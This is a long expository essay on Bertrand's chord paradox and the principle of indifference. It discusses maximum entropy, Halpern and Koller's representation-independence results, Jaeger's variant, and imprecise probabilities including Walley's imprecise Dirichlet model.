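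Jaynes also has to assume that the problem has a definite answer. He suggested presuming this of any problem until someone proves otherwise, partly "as a matter of courtesy" to the person who posed it. That courtesy is misplaced here, because Bertrand posed the problem to show that it had no answer.

Shackel argued in 2007 that Jaynes's symmetry requirement fails to resolve the paradox, and that the principle of indifference remains refuted. He objected that such solutions replace a general question with a restricted one. Specifying how someone chooses the chord usually gives an answer, but Shackel and Rowbottom later called this "merely an evasion". *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that the symmetries themselves give different results depending on how we select the chords. If so, Jaynes's principle still depends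 on a choice of method, as the principle of indifference did.

One can also use symmetry and accept that it settles less than Jaynes hoped. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) takes indifference to require only that the distribution stay the same when we rotate the circle. All three of Bertrand's distributions meet this requirement, and a theorem shows that the probability of a chord longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle can then be anything from 0 to 1. On this account there is no paradox, because the principle is only meant to narrow down the distributions, but Jaynes's objective Bayesianism needs it to pick out a single one.

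Marinoff (1994), in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, treats the original question as vague and gives different answers to different precise versions of it. *Yet Another Paradox Paper*, a recent preprint, instead appeals to what mathematicians conventionally mean by "at random". When nobody specifies a sampling method, the convention is to use the standard measure on the surrounding space, just as "a number at random between 0 and 100" means a uniform distribution. For straight lines in the plane, the usual candidate is the measure that rigid motions leave unchanged, which again gives 1/2. The convention is a good guide to what a geometer means by the question, but a reasoner who knows nothing about how a chord arose doesn't know whether the convention was followed.

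### Entropy over the set of chords

The abstract of Jaynes's paper mentions maximum entropy, but his argument doesn't use it, so Shackel and Rowbottom call the mention misleading. Calculating an entropy would have added little, though, since maximizing it would only have returned the density he had already derived from the symmetries.

Shackel and Rowbottom try to apply MaxEnt without this help. They observe that the set of chords has no measure of its own, nothing that gives the size of a collection of chords the way length gives the size of a line segment. To get a measure, we have to assign the chords to numbers or points and use the measure defined on those, as Bertrand did with distances, positions on the circumference and areas. There are infinitely many such assignments, and Shackel and Rowbottom allow every one-to-one function from the chords to a space that has a measure.

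On behalf of MaxEnt, they propose considering all the resulting distributions and choosing the one with the greatest differential entropy. They call this a kind of "meta-indifference" because it doesn't favour any function in advance. They then find three obstacles to this proposal.

**We may be unable to find the maximum.** Many entropy integrals have no exact solution, and we can approximate any one of them but not infinitely many. A general proof might identify the maximum without calculating each entropy, but Shackel and Rowbottom see no reason to expect one for such a large and unrestricted set. This matters because MaxEnt is meant to tell people which probabilities to adopt. They admit that the argument isn't conclusive. The argument also applies only to their unrestricted version, because once we fix a reference density, we can use the inequality ln y ≤ y − 1 to find the maximum without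 evaluating any integrals.

**Entropy may have no upper limit.** Shackel and Rowbottom consider this objection decisive. Infinitely many distributions on the chords have unbounded entropy, so they are "equally maximal". MaxEnt can therefore give a single answer only if they all assign the same probability to a longer chord. Excluding these distributions to avoid the problem leads to the third obstacle.

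### Does one half equal one?

The argument about unbounded entropy leads to what Shackel and Rowbottom call a "revenge paradox". It has five steps:

1. Some distributions on the chords have unbounded entropy, and MaxEnt has no reason to prefer any of them to the others.
2. For every such distribution there is a dual, which exchanges the probabilities of "longer" and "not longer". If one gives "longer" more than 1/2, its dual gives it less.
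3. So if they all agree about "longer", they must all give it 1/2.
4. The same reasoning applies to "less than half the side of the triangle", and to "between half the side and the whole side". If they agree about these, each must get 1/2 too.
5. These last two events exclude each other, and together they make up "not longer". So "not longer" has probability 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, although by step 3 it has probability 1/2.

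"Unbounded" in step 1 could mean two things. The entropies might all be finite but rise without limit, in which case no distribution has the maximum and MaxEnt gives no answer. Or the distributions might tie, which requires each to have infinite entropy. One distribution with infinite entropy has the density 1/(x (ln x)²) for x > e, because its probability spreads so thinly over such a long range.

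The dual in step 2 exists because we may match chords with numbers in any way. There are as many longer chords as other chords, in the sense that the two sets can be paired one-to-one. Under the density just given, a number has a 0.9 chance of lying between e and e¹⁰. If we match the longer chords with the numbers in that range and the remaining chords with the numbers above it, the probability of drawing a longer chord is 0.9. If we match them the other way round, it is 0.1. Both distributions have infinite entropy.

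But this example also shows that the distributions don't agree, so the supposition behind steps 3 and 4 is false. No probability distribution could give 1/2 to each of three mutually exclusive events. Deriving 1/2 = 1 therefore proves only that the tied distributions disagree, which is Bertrand's original problem rather than a new paradox. Shackel and Rowbottom's conclusion still holds, since MaxEnt has no unique answer.

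Shackel and Rowbottom argue that it doesn't matter whether a function matching chords with numbers makes geometrical sense, because MaxEnt was supposed to do the choosing. A defender of MaxEnt might object to such arbitrary matchings, but requiring smooth and sensible functions would not help. Any positive power of the distance from the centre is smooth, and each power gives a different answer when we make it uniform.

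Comparing entropies across different functions is the more serious difficulty. In the radius method, the distance from the centre is uniform between 0 and R. If R is one unit, the differential entropy is 0. If we use a unit a tenth as long, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.303, although the probabilities of the chords have not changed. Choosing the function with the highest entropy from all possible functions therefore favours those expressed in small units. Shackel and Rowbottom offer a proof that each distribution has only one entropy, but the proof holds the borrowed measure fixed, and a change of unit changes that measure.

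Entropy relative to a reference density m doesn't depend on the units, and it can't exceed zero when m integrates to one, so it also avoids the infinite values. Shackel and Rowbottom consider a closely related rule, which minimises the divergence from a prior distribution, and reject it because "we have no prior to start with". That describes the problem fairly, since a justified reference density for the chords would stop the entropy from being unbounded, but calculating entropies won't produce one.

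Shackel and Rowbottom argue that the original conflict returns even if we exclude the distributions with unbounded entropy and assume that the remaining entropies have a maximum. With no constraints, a uniform distribution has the greatest entropy, but we can make either the chord's distance from the centre uniform or its angle at a corner of the triangle. They treat the two distributions as having equal and maximal entropy, yet the first gives a probability of 1/2 that the chord is longer than the triangle's side, and the second gives 1/3. Strictly, the entropies are equal only if we scale both ranges to the same length, and MaxEnt then gives no reason to prefer either distribution. Shackel and Rowbottom present this argument only as a coda, but it is simpler than the one about infinite entropies and needs no strange functions.

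### Maximising entropy over length

Chechile (2023), in *Bertrand's Paradox Resolution and Its Implications for the Bing–Fisher Problem*, accepts that we must choose a variable and argues that the question chooses it for us. Bertrand asked about the length of a chord, so length is the "primary variate", the quantity over which to maximise entropy. Lengths run from 0 to 2R, and MaxEnt makes them uniform. The triangle's side has length √3R, so the probability of a longer chord is

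(2R − √3R)/2R = 1 − √3/2,

or about 0.134. This is none of Bertrand's three answers. Chechile objects that Bertrand's methods all favour long chords, and that a reasoner with no information about length shouldn't do this.

The calculation is right, and the rule is easy to follow. But we can describe the same event without mentioning length, by the chord's distance from the centre, by the angle between the radii to its ends, or by whether a square drawn on the chord is larger than one drawn on the side.

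| Quantity with a uniform distribution | Its range | When the chord is longer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0 to 2R | above √3R | 0.134 |
| Square of the length | 0 to 4R² | above 3R² | 1/4 |
| Angle between the ends, seen from the centre | 0° to 180° | above 120° | 1/3 |
| Distance from the centre | 0 to R | below R/2 | 1/2 |

Chechile accepts that a question about angles would have a different answer. The probability of an event then depends on which of several equivalent descriptions the questioner uses. A person who bets on a longer chord at Chechile's odds should also be willing to bet on a chord within R/2 of the centre at different odds, although the two bets always win and lose together. She can avoid this only by keeping the distribution from the original question and converting it for all the others. That makes her consistent, but her reference density then depends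 on which question was asked first.

To assign probabilities to chords, we need a way to measure collections of them. Length is the natural measure of a single chord, but it doesn't follow that chords between 1 and 2 centimetres long are as probable as those between 2 and 3.

### Wine and water

Richard von Mises posed a similar problem about a mixture of wine and water. Jaynes left it unsolved in 1973. He suspected that the problem might be overdetermined, because it leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could satisfy all the resulting symmetries.

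*A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox* (Parker and Jeynes, 2023) considers a version of the paradox by Jeffrey Mikkelson. The ratio of wine to water, w, lies between 1/3 and 3, and we want the probability that w is at most 2. A uniform distribution over w gives 5/8. The ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3, but a uniform distribution over it gives 15/16.

Parker and Jeynes reject uniform distributions for this problem. They multiply the ratio w by 3 to get x = 3w, which runs from 1 to 9, and use a density proportional to exp(−λx). They find λ using Benford's law, which says that in many real data sets small leading digits are more common than large ones, with a leading digit N occurring with probability proportional to ln(1 + 1/N). Treating 1 and 9 as leading digits in a large number base, they require the density at 1 to be about 6.58 times the density at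 9, as Benford's law gives. This makes λ about 0.235 and the probability that w is at most 2 about 0.816.

Starting from the inverse ratio changes the solution, although Parker and Jeynes say it does not. The density has the same formula, with the same λ, but it now describes the ratio of water to wine. The event "w is at most 2" becomes "water to wine is at least 1/2", and its probability is 0.869. Parker and Jeynes rely on the median being 1.114 in both cases. But if the median ratio of water to wine is 1.114, the median ratio of wine to water is 1/1.114, or about 0.897. So one calculation makes it probable that there is more wine than water, and the other makes the reverse probable.

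The answer also depends on how we write the limits. If we write 1/3 and 3 as 2/6 and 6/2 and follow the same steps, the scaled ratio runs from 4 to 36 and the probability becomes 0.833. We could require fractions in lowest terms, but then the rule would not be scale-invariant, and scale invariance was the reason for using Benford's law.

Even a corrected calculation would need a reason to apply Benford's law to this mixture. The law describes many collections of numbers, but nothing we know about the mixture places it in such a collection. Parker and Jeynes regard the law as universally valid and as a stand-in for the second law of thermodynamics. They also object to uniform distributions because λ = 0 would mean an infinite temperature. λ is related to temperature in a gas, but MaxEnt also gives λ = 0 for an ordinary die with an average of 3.5, and that implies nothing about the die's temperature.

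Symmetry gives a partial answer. If we know nothing that distinguishes wine from water, exchanging them should make no difference, so w is as likely to be below 1 as above it. This rules out a uniform distribution over either ratio, as well as both of Parker and Jeynes's distributions. But symmetry implies only that the probability of a ratio of at most 2 is between 1/2 and 1. Parker and Jeynes report that the mathematician Michael Deakin reached the same range.

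At least two simple distributions have the required symmetry. If the logarithm of the ratio is uniform, the probability is ln 6/ln 9, or about 0.815. If the share of wine in the mixture is uniform between 1/4 and 3/4, the probability is 5/6, which is Mikkelson's answer. Mikkelson prefers to use the amounts of the two liquids because he considers them primary and the ratio derivative, much as Chechile does with length. We would have good reason to agree with him if we learned that someone had filled a glass with wine to a random height between a quarter and three quarters full, then topped it up with water.

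## Whether any rule of inference can avoid the dependence

In both the wine-and-water and chord problems, MaxEnt gave a single answer only after someone had chosen a quantity to work with. Halpern and Koller show that any rule that avoids this choice by treating all equivalent descriptions alike also loses most of the conclusions that make such a rule useful.

### Colourful, red, blue and green

Suppose we know nothing about an object, and some rule gives "colourful" the probability α. Someone who has only the word "red" knows just as little, so if the choice of vocabulary makes no difference, "red" must also get α. The same goes for "blue" and "green". But "colourful" means "red, blue or green", and if an object can have only one colour, the probabilities of the three colours add up. So

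α = 3α,

which no α strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies. Setting α to 0 solves the equation, but only by making us certain that the object is colourless. We could also have started from the word "colourless", which would then get α too, and this would require α = 1 − α.

Allowing objects to have several colours doesn't help, because the same reasoning applies to "only red", "only blue" and "only green", and to "exactly one of the three colours".

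A more cautious rule might conclude only that the probability of "colourful" is at least 1/10. By the same rule, each of eleven mutually exclusive colours would have a probability of at least 1/10, so their total would be at least 11/10, more than the maximum of 1. With enough colours, the same argument refutes any lower limit above 0. An upper limit below 1 also fails, because it implies a lower limit above 0 for "colourless".

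*Invariant Equivocation* describes a rule that we apply to each sentence separately. If the evidence allows a sentence any probability from 0 to 1, we spread our belief evenly over that interval and adopt the mean. Every undecided sentence then gets 1/2, whatever words we use. But when there are three or more states, their probabilities sum to more than one, as they did for Keynes's book.

### Procedures and translations

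To prove a general result, Halpern and Koller had to define what counts as a rule and what counts as another description of the same situation. They considered rules that start from constraints alone, not those that condition a prior distribution on observations. An inference procedure of this kind selects some of the distributions that satisfy the constraints (at least one, if any exist), and its conclusions are the statements true of every selected distribution.

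The most cautious procedure is entailment, which selects all the distributions and therefore concludes only what the constraints guarantee. If we know nothing about colours, entailment tells us that the probability of "colourful" lies between 0 and 1. MaxEnt selects a single distribution, which makes the probability 1/2 if "colourful" is the only proposition. (Sometimes there is nothing for MaxEnt to select. If we know that the probability is strictly below 1/2, we can always raise the entropy by moving a little closer to 1/2.)

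It would be hard to escape the theorems by inventing an unusual rule, because their definition of an inference rule is very broad. Halpern and Koller show that it covers any way of drawing conclusions that meets a few modest conditions. Mainly, the conclusions must include what we already know and whatever follows logically from the conclusions themselves, must not contradict one another, and must not depend on how we word the constraints within a given vocabulary.

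Entailment is safe, but too weak for most purposes. Suppose we know that a bird flies with a probability of at least 0.9. Entailment doesn't let us conclude anything about whether red birds fly, because they might be rare and all flightless, yet most people would ignore the colour and expect a red bird to fly.

A change of description translates each event on one list into an event on another, and the translation must preserve "or" and "not". Halpern and Koller call such a translation an embedding. In the colour example, we translate "colourful" into the set of red, blue and green, and "colourless" into itself. A distribution that gives "colourful" a probability of 0.7 corresponds to every distribution that gives the three colours a total probability of 0.7, however it divides that total among them.

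A translation is faithful if it preserves which statements follow logically from which, as the colour embedding does. Translating both "red" and "round" as "heavy" would not be faithful, because the translations of "it is red" and "it is round" would imply each other, though the original statements don't.

An inference procedure is representation independent if, for every faithful embedding, it yields a conclusion from a set of constraints exactly when it yields the translated conclusion from the translated constraints. MaxEnt fails this test because it assigns "colourful" probability 1/2 on the list of two states and 3/4 on the list of four exclusive states. Entailment passes, and the question is whether any procedure can pass while also yielding conclusions that the constraints don't entail.

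### Linking two vocabularies

Halpern and Koller first tried a different condition, which they call robustness. It applies when we keep the old vocabulary and add a statement that links it to a new one, such as "an object is colourful if and only if it is red, blue or green". If the statement rules out no distribution over the old vocabulary that was possible before, our conclusions about that vocabulary should not change. MaxEnt violates this condition, because adding the definition raised the probability of "colourful" from 1/2 to 7/8.

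Halpern and Koller prove that every robust procedure is "essentially entailment". If entailment only tells us that a probability is between 0 and 1 inclusive, a robust procedure may exclude 0 and 1 themselves, but it can't narrow the range any further.

A case with three objects shows why. Suppose a procedure, given no information about them, yields the conclusion that each is colourful with a probability above 1/3. Now suppose we learn that exactly one of the three is colourful. This still allows any probability from 0 to 1 for each object alone, so a robust procedure must yield the same conclusion about each. But the three probabilities must now sum to 1, which is impossible if each is above 1/3. With a hundred objects, the same reasoning rules out any conclusion that the probability is above 1/100. The general proof uses overlapping events so that it also covers constraints that already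 restrict the probability.

The example also suggests that robustness is too strong a requirement. On learning that exactly one of three objects is colourful, it is sensible to lower the probability that a given object is colourful from 1/2 to 1/3. Robustness rules this out because the new fact doesn't restrict any single object. Halpern and Koller call the condition "deceptively strong". Representation independence is weaker, since under mild assumptions every robust procedure has it, but some procedures have it without being robust.

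### When the information is certain

Representation independence is still very restrictive. If we know only that particular events have probability 1, every representation-independent procedure is again essentially entailment. We can use it to conclude only that an event is certain, that it is impossible, or that its probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof generalises the argument about α. If a procedure gave an undecided event a probability above 1/N, we could find N faithful translations that all turn our knowledge into the same statement but turn the event into N mutually exclusive events. Each would need a probability above 1/N, so their total would exceed 1.

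This loss matters because, in a richer logical language, a certainty can be about a proportion, such as "90% of birds fly." If we also know that Tweety is a bird, and nothing else about Tweety, it is natural to be 90% confident that Tweety flies. A representation-independent procedure can conclude only that the probability is neither 0 nor 1.

Representation-independent procedures are less restricted when the constraints themselves concern probabilities. Halpern and Koller give an example for finite lists. If the constraints are equivalent to saying that some event has a probability of at least 1/4, the procedure infers that the probability is at least 1/3. Otherwise it infers only what follows logically. The procedure is representation independent because a faithful translation of "at least 1/4" has the same form.

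Nobody would want to reason like this, but the example matters because it contradicts a claim Halpern and Koller made in a 1995 version of their paper. They said that any representation-independent procedure that met a minimal condition about irrelevant information was essentially entailment for all constraints. Jaeger showed in 1996 that a procedure much like this one is a counterexample, and they corrected the claim in 2004. They now think that the conclusion needs full robustness. The abstract of the 2004 version still contains a sentence that closely resembles the old claim, so it is better to rely on the theorems.

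### Unrelated matters

Halpern and Koller prove the most damaging result, which is that no representation-independent procedure can satisfy even a minimal requirement of independence. The requirement is that when all the constraints concern one subject, the procedure should treat any event in that subject as independent of any event in a separate one. We usually treat two things as independent when we have no information that connects them, and MaxEnt does this automatically.

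A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose we know only that one object is colourful with a probability p between 1/3 and 2/3. A second object is colourful with an unknown probability q. Say that the two objects match if both are colourful or neither is. If we treat them as independent, the probability of a match is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, which are both at least 1/3, so the probability of a match is at least 1/3 whatever q is.

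Now we replace the second object with a playing card. We keep "the first object is colourful" and translate "the objects match" as "the card is a spade". The translation is faithful because the card may or may not be a spade, whether or not the first object is colourful. So a representation-independent procedure must give a spade a probability of at least 1/3. But the same argument applies to hearts, diamonds and clubs, and the four suits can't each have a probability of at least 1/3.

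It is hard to ignore irrelevant information without assuming independence by default. Halpern and Koller point out that if an inference procedure conditions on facts learned with certainty, as most people think it should, it can't both be representation independent and ignore irrelevant information. If we required representation independence, we could no longer ignore that a bird is red when we ask whether it flies.

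Replacing MaxEnt with another rule of the same general kind would not solve the problem. Paris, who defends MaxEnt, agrees with its critics on this point. He remarks in *What You See Is What You Get* that the examples against MaxEnt would be equally troublesome for any rule that respects symmetries, and he doesn't see what would be left of a rule that didn't respect them.

### Language invariance

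In a 1961 paper, the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a "criterion of linguistic invariance", which Halpern and Koller consider essentially the same as representation independence. He hoped to use it to defend one method of inductive inference against its rivals, but Barker pointed out in a commentary printed with the paper that Salmon's own method did not meet the criterion. Salmon proposed a modified method in 1963. It is unclear whether this method meets his criterion as he stated it, but the theorems imply that it can't be representation independent in Halpern and Koller's sense.

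In his 1994 book on uncertain reasoning, Paris divides the requirement into several weaker ones, considering only rules that select a single distribution. The renaming principle requires that nothing change when we relabel the cells one for one. Language invariance requires that nothing change when we add vocabulary we know nothing about. The principle of irrelevant information extends this to vocabulary we do know something about, provided that our knowledge doesn't connect it to the original question. MaxEnt satisfies all three.

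Paris's atomicity principle is more demanding. It requires the inferred probabilities to stay the same when we replace a simple proposition with a compound one, such as "there is life on Mars" with "there is plant life or animal life on Mars". Paris used an argument similar to the one about α to prove that no rule that selects a single distribution can satisfy this principle.

MaxEnt is therefore both "language invariant" and representation dependent. The two properties are compatible because language invariance covers only additions to the language that split every old cell into the same number of parts. In an example from Jaeger, we learn that a biased coin lands heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. MaxEnt gives heads 0.6, the permitted value closest to 1/2. Adding the proposition "the coin is a quarter" splits heads and tails into two cells each, and MaxEnt still gives heads 0.6.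 By contrast, describing life on Mars as plant life or animal life splits "life" into three cells but leaves "no life" as one.

This is still an advantage over some other rules. The centre-of-mass rule, which averages all the distributions that fit the constraints, gives heads a probability of 0.75. Jaeger finds this more intuitive than 0.6, since whoever reported the range probably saw a frequency near its middle. But adding "quarter" to the vocabulary lowers the answer to about 0.729, even though the coin's being a quarter has no known connection with how it lands. The answer falls because the rule now averages over distributions on four cells, and most of those distributions give heads a middling probability.

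The ranking is reversed for at least one kind of addition. *Invariant Equivocation* considers the case where we add sentences about chances, such as "the chance of heads is 0.7", but have no evidence about which of them are true. The centre-of-mass rule then leaves the old probabilities as they were, while Williamson's version of MaxEnt changes them. Paris's result about unrelated vocabulary doesn't apply here, because sentences about the chance of heads bear on heads.

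### Grouping outcomes by the constraints

Jaeger found a way to construct representation-independent versions of MaxEnt and many other rules by taking the list of outcomes from the constraints instead of the vocabulary. We put two outcomes in the same cell if the constraints don't distinguish between them, meaning that we can move any amount of probability from one to the other, in either direction, without affecting whether the constraints hold. We then apply MaxEnt to the cells with equal weights. This gives each cell a probability but doesn't determine how that probability divides among the outcomes inside. When the constraints are linear, a computer can find the cells efficiently.

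We can apply this version to several of the earlier examples.

| What we know | Vocabulary or list | Event | MaxEnt | Jaeger's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life has probability at most 0.9 | life | life | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Life has probability at most 0.9 | plant life, animal life | life | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| The average roll is 4.5 | six faces | six | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| The average roll is 4.5 | the six split into two | six | 0.420 | 0.347 |
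| Half of birds fly | bird, fly | bird | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Half of birds fly | bird, flying-bird | bird | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Nothing | colourful | colourful | 1/2 | 0 to 1 |
| Nothing | red, blue, green | colourful | 7/8 | 0 to 1 |

The two rows in each pair now agree. In the die example, both kinds of six count as 6 in the average, so they go into one cell and splitting the six has no effect. In the bird example, the constraint doesn't depend on whether non-birds fly, so all non-birds share a cell. When we know nothing, every outcome goes into the same cell, and we can't use the procedure to infer anything about colour. Halpern and Koller's theorem about certainties implies that it couldn't do much better.

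Jaeger acknowledges that the loss of precision is unavoidable because of Paris's result about rules that select a single distribution. Another drawback is that the answers can change abruptly. If the probability of life on Mars is limited to at most 0.9, 0.99 or 0.9999, Jaeger's version gives it 1/2. But a limit of 1 is no constraint, and the answer is then anything from 0 to 1. Jaeger suggests that this change is partly justified, because stating a limit on the probability of life excludes some numbers and also introduces life as a concept that we have to take into account.

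But the inferred distribution can then depend on which outcomes we mention, much as it depended on which list of outcomes we chose. Suppose we say of a die only that a six has a probability of at most 0.99. Jaeger's version puts the other five faces in one cell and gives a six 1/2, the answer that hardly anyone accepted. If we state the same limit for every face, each face becomes a separate cell and a six gets 1/6. The procedure is still representation independent, because these are different constraints. Yet a limit of 0.99 on the other faces is hardly a reason to change the probability of a six from 1/2 to 1/6.

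Jaeger's version also loses a property he calls obstinacy, following Paris and Vencovská. A rule is obstinate if learning something we have already concluded never changes our conclusions. Suppose an object is colourless, red or blue, and we know that "colourless" has a probability of at most 0.9. Red and blue share a cell, so "colourless" gets 1/2, and we can conclude that red has a probability of at most 1/2. If somebody then confirms this conclusion, the new constraint applies to red but not to blue, so they become separate cells and the probability of "colourless" drops from 1/2, which was Mrs Y's answer, to 1/3, which was Mr X's.

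Despite these losses, the method preserves much of what people like about MaxEnt. Jaeger proves that constraints on one subject still do not affect inferences about an unrelated one. No representation-independent procedure can guarantee full independence between separate subjects, but this one guarantees a weaker form, in which the lowest probability it allows for two unrelated events together is the product of their lowest probabilities, and the highest is the product of their highest.

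### Agreement between chosen descriptions

Halpern and Koller prefer to give up full representation independence and ask only for agreement between reasonable vocabularies. To build an inference procedure that does this, we choose a set of prior distributions for each list of outcomes. Given constraints, we replace each prior with the distribution that satisfies them and is closest to that prior in relative entropy. We then conclude only what is true of all the resulting distributions.

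MaxEnt uses a single prior on each list, the uniform one. Entailment corresponds to using every distribution as a prior, because those that already satisfy the constraints don't change. Many other procedures lie between these extremes. By a theorem, a given faithful translation leaves such a procedure unaffected if and only if each prior on either list has a counterpart on the other. Grünwald's theorem on compatible measures had already covered procedures with a single prior on each list.

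For example, suppose our priors on the list "colourful, colourless" are all the distributions that give "colourful" a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. On the list "red, blue, green, colourless", we take all the distributions in which the three colours total between 0.5 and 0.9. The two sets correspond, so the answers agree at first. If we then learn that the probability of "colourful" is at most 0.6, the priors above this limit move down to it, and the range becomes 0.5 to 0.6 on both lists. We only have to make the priors correspond at the start, because updating preserves the agreement.

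Halpern and Koller use this method to keep default independence. They take as priors all the distributions in which separate subjects are independent. If we learn that an object is colourful with probability 0.6 and heavy with probability 0.5, we can conclude that it is both with probability 0.3. The conclusion stays the same if we divide "colourful" into red, blue and green, or list weight before colour. More generally, the results don't change under any faithful translation that keeps each subject separate, or when the subjects are reordered. They may change under a translation that mixes subjects, such as the one from "the objects match" to "the card is a spade", which turned a relation between two objects into a fact about one card.

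This is a good compromise if we want to keep independence. But the procedure yields no conclusions of its own within a single subject. If we know nothing about an object's colour, the probability of "colourful" can be anything from 0 to 1, as it is under entailment. To get a narrower range, we need a smaller set of priors, and neither the theorem nor the constraints determine which one. We also have to decide which changes of description are reasonable.

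### Are there too many faithful translations?

The theorems require agreement under every faithful translation, but one might object that some of these translations change the situation being described. Halpern and Koller give an example themselves. In a version about smoking, we know only that somebody smokes, and we want the probability that Dan does. We then translate "x smokes" as "x smokes, and so do Ann, Bob and 98 other people we can name". Our knowledge that somebody smokes becomes the knowledge that all hundred named people smoke.

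Logically, the hundred names might all belong to one person, so the translation adds no logical information, and the general argument shows that it is faithful. But nobody would expect the probability that Dan smokes to stay the same, especially in a small village. Many reasoning systems that assume different names refer to different people would have to treat the two cases differently. Halpern and Koller concede that faithful translations don't always match our idea of a reasonable change of description, at least in languages that can refer to individuals.

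They doubt that a better definition would rescue representation independence. Their proof method worked for all the many definitions they tried. The argument about α uses only two kinds of translation, from "colourful" to "red, blue or green" and from "colourful" to a single colour such as "red", and neither is as strange as the hundred names. They consider both translations very natural and would not want a definition that excluded them.

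The first is natural because it preserves meaning. The second is less obviously natural. "Red" doesn't mean "colourful", and the only reason to give them the same probability is that we know equally little about each. Halpern and Koller are willing to exclude translating "red" as "sparrow", although we may know equally little about those two. If a procedure need only respect meaning, the argument about α fails. We can give red, blue and green 1/4 each and "colourful" 3/4, and keep these figures whichever of the words we use.

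But a procedure that works only with constraints can't do this, because before we apply any constraints, it treats "colourful" and "red" alike, as two undecided propositions. To keep the figures fixed, we need a prior distribution that we translate along with the words, as we did with the reference density for the side and volume of a cube.

So the theorems apply to rules that are supposed to supply a prior, such as MaxEnt with equal weights, and aren't a problem for someone who already has one. A person who knows nothing about the object's colour can consistently use 3/4 in every vocabulary, but could just as consistently have used 1/2. Halpern and Koller mention that the statistician Peter Walley avoided this choice, for one class of statistical problems, by representing ignorance with a set of priors.

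## Answering with a range of probabilities

A person who has no reason to choose between 1/2 and 3/4 for "colourful" can decline to choose. She keeps a set of distributions and reports the lowest and highest probabilities they give to an event. Philosophers call these beliefs imprecise. If she has no information, her set contains every distribution, and any event that is neither certain nor impossible gets the range from 0 to 1.

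This range is the same in every vocabulary, so Mr X and Mrs Y can agree on 0 to 1 for outcome 1. If there is a constraint, we keep every distribution that satisfies it. If a die's average roll is 4.5, the probability of a six ranges from 0 to 0.7, however many cells we split the six into. Wide ranges are hard to avoid, because Halpern and Koller proved that an inference method that doesn't depend at all on how the problem is described can conclude little beyond what the premises entail.

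Some philosophers think a wide range is also the more honest answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an argument by Chandler, inspired by Bertrand. If we suspend judgment about a quantity X, we should treat intervals of equal size alike, and we should also suspend judgment about 1/X, which describes the same thing. (For example, the time ice takes to fall through a cloud is proportional to 1 divided by its speed.) The set of all distributions meets both requirements, but no single distribution does, because a uniform distribution over X is not uniform over 1/X.

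A range can also distinguish ignorance from knowledge of a symmetry. We give heads a probability of exactly 1/2 if we know that a coin is fair, and a range of 0 to 1 if we know nothing about its bias. With a single distribution, we would say 1/2 in both cases. *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008) makes a similar distinction for repeated observations. It argues that a model that treats the categories symmetrically is justified only if we believe that the underlying process is symmetrical, and that ignorance of the process is not enough.

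### Marbles in a bag

A probability range of 0 to 1 is of little use unless observations can narrow it. Walley (1996) considers a bag of coloured marbles whose contents are completely unknown. We draw some marbles, putting each one back, and want the probability that the next will be red. We may not even know which colours are possible, so Walley requires that the answer not depend on the sample space we use to record the draws.

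A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the unknown proportions θ₁, …, θ_K of the K colours in the bag. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

θ₁^(st₁ − 1) × … × θ_K^(st_K − 1),

where s is a positive number and the t's are positive and sum to one. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains that tⱼ is the proportion of colour j that we expect before any draws, while s determines how tightly the distribution concentrates around those expectations. If k of the first n marbles are red, and t is the expected proportion of red, the probability that the next is red is

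(k + st)/(n + s).

This is a weighted average of the observed frequency k/n and the prior expectation t, with weights n and s. The prior therefore counts for as much as s extra draws.

If we merge two colours, we add their t's and keep s the same, so a Dirichlet prior that we translate correctly gives the same answer on every list. The answer can change when we use a rule that bases the prior on the list. For example, a uniform prior over the possible proportions has stⱼ = 1 for every colour, so s equals the number of colours. If three of ten marbles drawn are red, the next is red with probability 4/12 on the list "red, not red" and 4/13 on the list "red, blue, other".

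Walley keeps s fixed and uses every Dirichlet prior with that s. The expected proportion t can then be anything strictly between 0 and 1, so the probability of red lies between

k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s).

The other colours do not appear in either formula. The table compares this range, for three red marbles in ten draws, with four standard priors that Bernard lists.

| Prior | Value of stⱼ for each colour | 2 colours | 3 colours | 10 colours |
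|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Bayes–Laplace) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.308 | 0.200 |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 0.318 | 0.304 | 0.233 |
| Perks | 1/K | 0.318 | 0.303 | 0.282 |
| Haldane | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Walley, s = 2 | any, with total 2 | 0.250 to 0.417 | 0.250 to 0.417 | 0.250 to 0.417 |

Haldane's prior also gives the same answer for every list, but at a high price. With s = 0 the probability is just the observed frequency, so after drawing one red marble we would be certain that the next is red. (It is also not a proper probability distribution, because its total is infinite.)

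Walley's range reflects how much we have observed. With two colours, any of the symmetric proper priors gives red a probability of 1/2 both before the first draw and after we have drawn a hundred marbles of each colour. Walley's range is 0 to 1 before the first draw and 0.495 to 0.505 after those two hundred draws. He also applied the model to trials of two treatments for heart and lung failure in newborn babies, to examine which treatment worked better and when to stop the trials.

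### The choice of s

The answer no longer depends on the list, but it does depend on s. R-universe, a catalogue of statistical software, reproduces an example of Walley's in which one of six marbles is red. The range for red is 0.143 to 0.286 with s = 1, and 0.125 to 0.375 with s = 2. As s approaches 0, the range shrinks to Haldane's answer. As s grows, the range widens towards 0 to 1 whatever we have observed, and Bernard comments that we then never learn anything.

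Walley suggests setting s to at most 2, according to *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022). The requirement that lists must agree gives no reason to choose 2 over 1 or 5. Setting s = 2 also doesn't cover every standard prior, since the uniform and Jeffreys answers for ten colours fall below the range in the table. To always include the uniform prior's answer, we would have to raise s with the number of colours, and then the range would depend on the list again.

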